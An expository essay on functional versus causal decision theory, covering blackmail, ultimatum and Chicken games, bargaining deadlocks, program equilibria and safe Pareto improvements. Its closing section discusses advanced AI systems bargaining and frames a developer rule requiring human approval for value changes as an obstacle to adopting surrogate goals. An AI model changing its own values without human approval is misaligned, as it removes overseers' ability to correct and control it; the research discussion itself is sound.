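Refusing is cheaper only if r is below 0.001. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of r = 0.0009, where refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. The unlucky few who receive a letter lose the whole million, and each of them knows as she refuses that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If the error rate is a little above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. (The paper illustrates this with a rate of 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

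Blackmailers may also miss some of the people who would pay. If they threaten payers with probability s, paying costs s × $1,000, and refusing is cheaper when

r / s < demand / harm

So refusers must receive threats less than a thousandth as often as payers do. When the man with the hammer asked for $10 and the window was worth $100, the ratio was one tenth. CDT used the same ratio as a threshold for the probability that he would throw the hammer if the owner refused. In FDT, the choice also depends on how much a policy of refusing reduces the number of threats.

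Someone who threatens people without predicting their responses threatens refusers and payers equally often, so r equals s. If he is sure to carry out his threat, refusing costs a thousand times as much as paying in the blackmail case, and FDT recommends paying, as CDT does. FDT recommends refusing only when the expectation of a refusal would have prevented the threat, so it does not contain a rule against giving in to threats.

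This makes FDT's protection fragile when the harm is large and the demand is small. Suppose that one blackmailer in a hundred writes to everyone, the rest predict perfectly, and the victim cannot tell which kind has written to her. Then r is 0.01 and refusing costs $10,000 on average, which is more than the $1,000 demanded, so an FDT agent pays. The 99 careful blackmailers can foresee this, so they write to her as well. A blackmailer can also try to get an FDT agent to pay by asking for less. If the demand is $100 instead of $1,000, refusing is the cheaper policy only when r is below one in ten thousand.

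Refusal also does little against a blackmailer who relies on a generalization, such as that most people pay. It would help only if many of the people behind the generalization decide the way the victim does, so that supposing her procedure gives a different answer means supposing they answer differently too.

Refusing a low offer is much safer than refusing a ruinous threat. Suppose a proposer offers $5 if he expects the responder to refuse anything less, and $1 if he expects her to accept anything. If he mistakes a refuser for an accepter with probability r, a policy of refusing earns her $5 × (1 − r) on average, while a policy of accepting earns her $1. Refusing is therefore better whenever r is below 0.8. When he does make the mistake, refusing costs her only $1, so the same theory supports refusing much more firmly in the ultimatum game.

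### Useful dispositions and ruinous acts

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone who will be ruined unless he makes a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen to him again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Under FDT, he should refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the victim is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer choose to avoid it.

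By the calculation above, FDT recommends this only if the blackmailer is an extremely accurate predictor. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the victim should refuse only if fewer than one refuser in a million gets a letter. This requirement makes the case rarer but doesn't answer the objection, since Schwarz can stipulate any accuracy he likes.

William MacAskill, another philosopher, did so in a 2019 critique of FDT. An agent must take either the left-hand box, which is free, or the right-hand box, which costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left-hand box if she expected the agent to take the right-hand one. The agent can see the bomb. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because people who would take it even when they see a bomb almost never find one there, and so save $100. Nobody makes a threat in this case,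 but it has the same structure as the $1 blackmail and resembles Parfit's objection about the woman who dies rather than hand over a coconut.

Schwarz allows that his verdict on the $1 case is not much of an argument, because neither side can prove its judgment from premises that the other accepts. His more substantial point is that whether FDT agents do better depends on the comparison, as it did in Greene's two experiments. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who follow CDT do far better, but FDT agents may do better over their whole lives because they receive fewer letters. An engineer could use the comparison of whole lives to decide which decision rule to build into an agent. Schwarz thinks that question is reasonable, but he doesn't think the answer settles which act is rational for someone who already has the letter.

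A reader commenting on Schwarz's post objected that an FDT agent facing a perfect predictor never gets the letter, so the supposed loss can't happen, and that with a fallible predictor, such losses are rarer than the losses FDT avoids. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors, and that he agreed about the averages for purely selfish agents. But he denies that average success in a population is the right test. He thinks it is better to judge a theory by how well it does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. His test includes only what happens after the letter has arrived, so it favors CDT for the same reason that the other test favors FDT. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove his test is better.

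Another reply is that the victim may be unable to tell whether she is really facing the threat. If the blackmailer predicts her response by imagining or simulating it, her current thoughts might be part of the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein say that their updateless agent acts as if it could not tell the difference. When a reader put a similar argument to Schwarz, he answered that he is sure he is real and that no decision of his could make him merely hypothetical. The argument has some force if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation, but little if the prediction comes from a psychological profile, because a profile has no thoughts that the victim could confuse with her own.

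Yudkowsky and Soares also object that CDT itself advises agents to bind themselves when there is time. They think it wasteful to need warning, foresight and perhaps a fee to get what an agent could get by simply refusing, and they doubt that a theory that advises its own replacement can be the correct account of rational choice. They acknowledge that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this consequence. Someone who thinks that the rationality of an act and the rationality of a disposition are separate questions has no reason to be embarrassed by it.

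One compromise is to read FDT as a theory of which commitments it would be good to have made. This preserves most of FDT's practical advice without implying that refusing to give in is the better act once a blackmail letter has arrived. The two readings differ for an agent who never made a commitment, or who could have made one only after the prediction, as in retro blackmail. On the usual reading, she should still refuse. On the commitment reading, she has no reason to refuse unless she also accepts that she should keep commitments she would have made but didn't.

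Schwarz adds that agents who resist blackmail need not follow FDT. A man with enough pride would rather expose his blackmailer and be ruined than submit, so CDT recommends that he refuse, and blackmailers who know him will leave him alone. CDT still recommends that the purely selfish victim in the critics' example pay. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would choose a CDT agent who cares what happens to other people. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem almost never arises.

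### What depends on a decision procedure?

FDT also requires an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. If her procedure answers "refuse" to an input, it cannot answer "pay" to the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 3159. Yet she has to work out what else would be different if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general method for this. An agent needs a map of what depends on what to apply their formula, and they call finding such a map from observation perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them.

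Schwarz finds this less reassuring. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. FDT agents who reasoned that way could conclude that, if their procedure recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. He also asks whether an agent who supposes a different answer to one problem should suppose that her answers to other problems stay the same. If they may change, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. MacAskill raises the related objection that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes are carrying out the same calculation.

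The map of what depends on an agent's decision is easy to draw for a single blackmailer who has the victim's code, but harder when other people also use the theory. Schwarz imagines a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A CDT agent in the same position would have none and be happier. The son's supposed benefit comes from his father's decision, so it cannot be a reward for the son's own disposition.

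Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT gets better results to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent would do in the case at hand. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness. Schwarz replies that a CDT agent can define fairness differently, since the outcome in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box. Without an agreed definition, FDT's better results on chosen examples cannot show that it is the better theory in general.

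### Does selection favor FDT agents?

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to replace such arguments with a simulated contest. Agents play a game many times, successful ones reproduce, unsuccessful ones die, and a few change type at random. In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperate, and agents who always defect, as CDT recommends. Before playing, each player gets a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time.

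An FDT agent cooperates when the signal indicates that the other player is also an FDT agent, and defects otherwise. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8 points, CDT agents 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. FDT agents later make up most of the population. When the signal is right only 60% of the time, FDT agents never cooperate, so they do no better than CDT agents. They begin to gain an advantage when it is right about 65% of the time. They can also take over from a large CDT majority, but only if random changes keep adding FDT agents until they meet one another often enough.

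The second game is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see what is in both boxes. The smaller prize is always there, and the predictor adds the larger one if he expects the agent to leave the smaller prize on seeing both. FDT agents leave it and CDT agents take it. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100. FDT agents quickly took over. When Topper drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, they took over in three of six runs.

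In the third game, everyone tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents. This is the weakest of the three results, because Topper's CDT agents ignore the guesses of other CDT agents, which CDT does not require. Topper acknowledges that this makes their reasoning rather shallow.

These simulations support the engineer's claim that an agent can profit from a disposition that others detect. They are weaker evidence about threats, since none of the games includes one. The accuracy that was enough in the prisoner's dilemma would not be enough in the window example. Suppose that people with hammers can tell with 90% accuracy whether a shop owner would pay, and threaten only those they expect to pay. Payers then lose 0.9 × $10 = $9 on average and refusers lose 0.1 × $100 = $10, so FDT agents would pay, like everyone else. At 99%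 accuracy, payers lose $9.90 and refusers $1, and refusal would spread. In the mechanical blackmail case, even 99% accuracy would be far too low.

Topper's CDT agents also have no way to bind themselves. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that this limitation matters a great deal. In discussion with readers of the post, he says that selection favors agents that others treat better after observing them, and that a CDT agent can become one by making visible commitments. Selection does not favor an agent for doing what would have been useful had it been able to influence others' expectations, if it never had that opportunity.

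DiGiovanni's example is a game in which a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he pays $10,000 to anyone he predicts would have given him $100 on tails. On tails, he asks for the $100. A CDT agent who hears about the game beforehand commits to paying, since this is worth $4,950 on average. One who hears about it only after the coin has landed tails keeps her $100. DiGiovanni thinks that selection would work against agents who pay in the second situation.

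That depends on whether the man can recognize people who pay even without a commitment. If he can, they collect $10,000 whenever the coin lands heads, and selection favors them. If not, they lose money by paying and gain nothing. DiGiovanni's argument is sound when the man can't recognize them, but Topper's simulations cover only cases where he can, because the simulated agents' dispositions are always visible.

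One of DiGiovanni's readers replied that if CDT agents keep turning themselves into something like FDT agents, it is fair to say that CDT is losing the competition. DiGiovanni answered that these agents change only where the change influences someone, and continue to follow CDT everywhere else. He compared them to people who follow strict rules because doing so has good consequences, and who still care about consequences.

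In retro blackmail, the CDT program declines to commit to refusing, because the researcher already has its code, and it keeps paying him. He never threatens a program whose designers made it refuse from the start. If people with old copies of a program's code often made such threats, selection would favor the program built to refuse, and the CDT program could not remove its disadvantage by making commitments of its own.

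## What happens when two refusers meet

In the examples so far, FDT does well because only one side follows it. A CDT proposer who knows that an FDT responder will refuse anything below $9 offers her $9. But if he follows FDT too, he would gain from being someone who never offers more than $1, just as she would from being someone who refuses anything below $9. If both act on this, he offers $1, she refuses it, and they both get nothing.

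Yudkowsky admits that this is a difficulty for logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes FDT and its updateless relatives. LDT tells an agent, roughly, to do what she would have committed herself to do. Two such agents seem to end up in what he calls "precommitment warfare", since neither has any way to commit "logically first". A proposer who gives $9 to any responder who has rewritten herself to accept only $9 gives responders a reason to rewrite themselves that way. When Yudkowsky last updated his page, in 2016, nobody had derived a formal solution.

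### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

He suggests an informal one. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 is fair, perhaps because it is the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join. If she refuses everything below $5, she and a proposer who honestly believes that $4.99 is fair will get nothing. If she always accepts some lower offer, a proposer who can predict her will make that offer. She therefore accepts an offer q below $5 with probability

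p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

An offer of $4 has an 83.2% chance of being accepted. The proposer keeps $6 if it is, so his expected payoff is $4.99, a cent less than he would get from a fair offer. (Yudkowsky gives $4.98 because he rounds the probability to 83%.) With an exponent of 1, every offer up to $5 would be worth $5 to him. The extra 0.01 makes offers below $5 worth slightly less.

| Offer | Chance she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Average loss to both together |
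|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 | $3.78 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

The responder bears nearly all of the loss, so the rule does not make the two sides equal. It does stop the proposer from profiting by offering less than the responder thinks is fair. If the proposer honestly thinks he deserves $6, they still reach a deal about five times in six.

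The proposer can protect himself in a similar way. Against a responder who accepts only $9, Yudkowsky suggests offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, so that she earns $4.50 on average. He could offer $9 up to 55% of the time, which would earn her $4.95. A CDT proposer offers her $9 every time and keeps $1, while a proposer who offers it 55% of the time keeps 55 cents on average. He gives up 45 cents so that nobody gains by becoming such a responder. Yudkowsky applies this only to opponents that someone designed, so a farmer still has no reason to turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

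Some waste may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky proposed the scheme after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and give the parties no incentive to lie about what they want.

But the incentive to be fair is very small. Offering $1 instead of $5 costs the proposer only about three cents on average, so if more than about one responder in 138 accepts any offer, he does better by offering everyone $1. Similarly, if responders accept $3 with 70% probability, but more than one in 14 is a "dove" who accepts it with 90% probability, the proposer does better by offering $3 than $5. Yudkowsky recognizes this danger and thinks it may be why people refuse low offers more often than his rule requires.

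With an exponent of 2, more than 36% of responders would have to accept any offer for a $1 offer to be worthwhile to the proposer. But an honest offer of $4 would then succeed only 69% of the time, and the average loss would rise from $1.68 to $3.06. A responder who wants to discourage exploitation more strongly has to waste more money in honest disagreements.

### Chicken and threats

The rule extends to other games. The agent decides what a fair outcome would be worth to the other party. If the other party insists on more, the agent gives in with a probability just low enough that insisting yields, on average, slightly less than the fair amount.

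Suppose that in Chicken the fair outcome gives each driver 3, and that one driver has thrown out his steering wheel. He gets 5 if the other driver swerves and 0 if they crash, so she should swerve slightly less than 60% of the time to keep his average below 3. They then crash about 40% of the time and she averages about 0.6, whereas a CDT driver would swerve and get 1. If a crash gave each of them −100 instead of 0, she could swerve about 98% of the time and still keep his average below 3.

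When one side makes a threat, the fair outcome is the one that would have happened without the threat. The man who binds himself to throw his hammer unless the shop owner pays comes out ahead only if she pays more than a third of the time, so she has to pay less often than that to make the threat unprofitable. If he makes the threat anyway, she loses about $70 on average, compared with $10 if she simply paid.

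The rule does much better against the mechanical blackmailer, who gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses. Refusing one letter in a thousand is enough to deter her. A victim who follows this policy and gets a letter anyway loses about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 for a victim who always refuses. Always refusing is cheaper than always paying only if refusers receive letters less than a thousandth as often as payers do. Refusing one time in a thousand is cheaper than always paying if the victim receives letters less than half as often as payers do. Occasional refusal therefore makes FDT's protection much less fragile, provided the blackmailer knows the policy and would suffer from carrying out her threat.

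Carrying out a threat would not hurt some threateners. A government that jails one tax evader encourages everyone else to pay, so it may gain from doing so. A citizen who sometimes refuses to pay does not deter the government and sometimes goes to jail.

The rule also needs a standard of fairness. Two people dividing $10 may differ by only a dollar about what is fair, but parties to a complicated dispute may differ so much that they rarely reach a deal. They could adjust their standards after each refusal, but then either party could lower the other's standard by refusing often.

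### When the other side does not respond

Under what DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy, a bargainer demands a fair share and rejects unfair offers in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this policy would solve the bargaining problem only if nearly everyone in important bargains adopted it or the other party chose the best response to it.

He doubts that the other party will do so. The responder did not choose her policy as a best response to the proposer's, because the proposer could have exploited that. He may ignore her policy for the same reason. If he thinks many people give in to a demand that takes no account of their policies, he can gain by demanding $8 from everyone. The small incentive in Yudkowsky's rule makes this objection stronger, because he needs only a few people to give in.

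DiGiovanni also does not expect everyone to adopt the policy. Two LDT agents may not reason alike enough to choose it together, because agents who share a decision theory can still describe the situation differently, rely on different evidence and use different shortcuts. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents. An agent who expects the other to concede has a reason to make her own decision less dependent on his.

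Commenting on DiGiovanni's post, a reader named interstice objects that agents don't need such a close connection. An agent might see from the other's code that it would refuse a high demand, or learn that most agents accept only roughly fair ones. DiGiovanni answers that an agent making a high demand can reason the same way, hoping the other will see its commitment and ask for less. Insisting on fairness is also risky if some agents have committed to high demands. He still expects extreme demands to be unusual, because more agents would accept fair ones.

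He also considers an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, in which each side starts from the outcome it thinks fair and makes a series of counteroffers. One party might start at 100 for each, then offer 98 for herself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The other party does the same from his own starting point until their offers meet. Neither gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness, because every further concession makes both worse off.

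A bargainer who expects his counterpart to back down may still refuse to join an arrangement to avoid the worst conflict. If he joined, she would know that they would avoid that conflict, and she might demand more. She could promise to demand no more than she would have if he had stayed out, but she would have to prove what she would have done in a situation that never arose.

### Updateless agents with different expectations

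DiGiovanni argues that updatelessness does not solve the problem either. If two updateless drivers both refuse to let the other's commitment influence them, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each acts on her initial probability that the other will swerve. With the payoffs used earlier, they crash if both probabilities are above one third, and nothing ensures that their initial expectations are compatible.

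DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness can prevent some mistakes. An agent may have committed to one standard of fairness only because she had not thought of another. A policy that lets agents reconsider when they discover another standard could help the two AGIs in Kokotajlo's story, who fought over different bargaining formulas.

If a driver will swerve on seeing that her opponent has no steering wheel, he has a reason to throw his out. She can remove that reason by ignoring such information, but then she crashes if he has thrown out his wheel anyway. She can't learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because her decision would depend on what she had learned, and he could exploit that. Even thinking carefully about what he will do can reveal whether he will throw out his wheel. She therefore has to decide early, when she knows little, which discoveries should affect her choice.

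Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because she responds to it as her earlier self would have wanted. Critics accept this, but point out that the earlier self still had to decide which discoveries should change what she does. Earlier selves with different expectations would decide differently, and their policies could clash.

Another suggestion is that she go straight often enough to make the other driver regret his commitment. This is probabilistic acceptance again, and it has the same weakness, because he might have a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from his.

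A third proposal is that agents ignore observations but always use the results of their own calculations, so that nobody has a reason to avoid thinking. This would work well if everyone adopted it, but an agent who expected the others to keep thinking and then give way could still gain by committing before she had finished thinking.

Very intelligent agents might avoid this deadlock, as optimists expect, but it is hard to know. More intelligence would make bargainers better at coordinating and also better at getting a larger share, and either ability could matter more. Intelligence helps less when an agent has to beat a copy of itself than when the task has a fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, because the copy improves too.

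### Programs that read each other

Agents who can inspect each other's code have another option, and they don't need LDT to use it. In the prisoner's dilemma from Topper's simulations, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. Each player could submit a program to play for her. DiGiovanni describes a classic program, due to McAfee, that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

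If a CDT player expects the other player to submit this program, she gets 7 by submitting it too and at most 4 by submitting anything else. CDT recommends submitting it, because her choice of program causes the other program to cooperate. Both players could instead submit programs that always defect, so they still need some reason to expect the better result.

McAfee's program is fragile, since one extra character in the code would make it defect. DiGiovanni mentions two less fragile methods: a program can look for a proof that the other will cooperate, or it can simulate the other program and copy what it does. With the second method, each program needs a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation, or two of them could simulate each other forever.

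These programs solve a problem of trust between players who want the same outcome, but in bargaining the players want different outcomes. One program might claim $7 of the $10 if the other is a particular program that claims $3, and all $10 otherwise. If that second program claims $3 against the first and all $10 against any other, neither player can gain by changing her program. The same method supports an even split, or almost any other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe this as a limit on many results about commitment, which show that the players can reach any efficient outcome that gives each at least what she could guarantee alone, but not how they could agree on one.

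Transparency can even make the conflict worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that although transparency lets agents verify cooperative commitments, it also makes aggressive ones more credible and therefore more attractive.

### A cheaper conflict with the same winner

A safe Pareto improvement reduces the harm from a disagreement without resolving it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. If both send troops to annex it, they will fight. Each country leaves the decision to a representative whose judgment it trusts. Before the representatives choose, the countries can jointly limit the representatives' options and change their goals.

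Suppose the countries tell their representatives to claim the desert or stay out, in either case without using troops, but to choose as if two conflicting claims would lead to war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so one who would have given way to avoid a war still gives way. If both would have insisted, the countries have a dispute over the desert but no war. Nobody has to agree on a fair division or predict what the representatives will do.

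This depends on an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally, which is that players will reach corresponding outcomes in two games if the games have the same structure and no plainly inferior options. The countries must also be able to rely on each other's instructions. If only Aliceland's representative leaves his troops at home, Bobbesia's can invade.

An ordinary compromise is harder to reach. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers whether two people should play Chicken or receive $5 each, and notes that the better choice depends on how they would play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will think a compromise benefits her. Even a driver who expects to lose may claim otherwise to get a better deal.

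Sauerberg and Oesterheld replace the dangerous game with what they call a token game. The drivers privately write "straight" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them together. Binding agreements then determine what they do on the road and who pays whom. To preserve the structure of the original game, the agreements must change each driver's payoffs by a rule of the form

new payoff = m × old payoff + b

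where m is positive. Each driver can have her own m and b, but they must be the same for all four outcomes. Padding the cars breaks this rule because it improves only the crash. Adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the threshold for going straight at one third.

The drivers need a source for that extra amount. If the payoffs are in dollars, every outcome except a crash is worth $6 to the two drivers together, so they can't finance a bonus for every outcome by paying each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead have the drivers sell an outsider a contract that pays $6 if both write "straight". In that case both drivers actually swerve, gain $3 each and pay the $6 to the outsider. Each is left with nothing from the game, just as after a crash, but keeps her half of the contract's price.

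In the equilibrium where both drivers randomize, they crash four times in nine, so the contract is worth $6 × 4/9 = $2.67. If the outsider pays that much, each driver gets an extra $1.33 whatever happens. Nobody crashes, and each driver's average payoff rises from $1.67 to $3.

The outsider takes an ordinary gamble. He profits when the drivers clash, so he must not be able to influence them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also require that the drivers make no other commitments before the sale, because the drivers could use them to make a clash more likely and raise the price. The price must stay hidden from the drivers until they have played, because they might learn from it what the outsider expects them to do.

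In other games, the players can improve their payoffs without an outsider. In one version of Chicken, a clash gives each player −9, and one player has an extra option, conceding, that gives the other 8 and herself nothing. She would never choose it alone, but together the players can use it and divide the 8. This lets them replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5, so a payoff of 1 becomes 3 and the clash becomes −2. To give the clash that value, they collide with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

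Even destroying money can help, because it can lower a payoff that would otherwise be too high to fit the rule. But in a two-player game where token games work only if money is destroyed, they can make only one of the players better off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer found that, under some of their assumptions, searching for a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The versions with payments and money burning are easier to find because linear programming, a standard technique, can compute them efficiently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments or money burning produced improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, since every extra dollar for one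 player could have gone to the other. The players can therefore face the bargaining problem again, although they now have less to lose.

### Who would agree to it?

The Center on Long-Term Risk posted its agenda on these methods in April 2026. Under one proposal, two AI systems that fail to agree would accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting. The Center suggests single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

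It also explains when a surrogate goal would work. Suppose the shop owner hangs a worthless pane of glass beside her window and binds herself to respond to threats against the pane exactly as she would to threats against the window. If the pane is slightly easier for the man to break, he will threaten the pane. He is as likely to get his $10 as before, but if she refuses and he throws the hammer, she loses nothing of value.

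An agent may refuse to take part in a safe Pareto improvement because it fears that others will then demand more, as with the padded cars. DiGiovanni writes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that even parties who stay out could raise their demands, and that the agents may also insist on different improvements.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) proposes programs that renegotiate when their demands clash. Each player accepts a fallback only if it leaves the other no better off than giving in completely would. Suppose two players are splitting $10, and she demands $8 while he demands $6. Giving in would leave her with $4 and him with $2, so they settle for those amounts instead of getting nothing. If he had demanded $7, he would still get $2 and she would get $3.

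In this example he neither gains nor loses by raising his demand against hers. She therefore wants some assurance that the fallback did not encourage him to ask for more. The agenda considers two conditions. Participation independence requires his demand to be the same as if she had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence requires it to be the same as if he had known beforehand that she would not take part. An agent who always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% had he known that the other would stay out, meets the first condition and fails the second. The prospect of a less harmful conflict encouraged him to ask for more, and he may now face a real fight against someone who never agreed to the fallback.

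DiGiovanni has not settled whether the second condition is necessary. The existing proof that agents would choose to take part assumes that they commit simultaneously and can verify how the others would have acted in different circumstances. It also assumes they believe that anyone who stays out will not bargain harder against those who take part. He reports unpublished work suggesting that simultaneous commitment may not be essential, but wants to check this more carefully.

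He expects advanced AI systems to use these methods by default, but thinks that they or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If nobody was available to approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal, even to make a war less destructive. The center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out these methods. DiGiovanni says that the models the center has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material.
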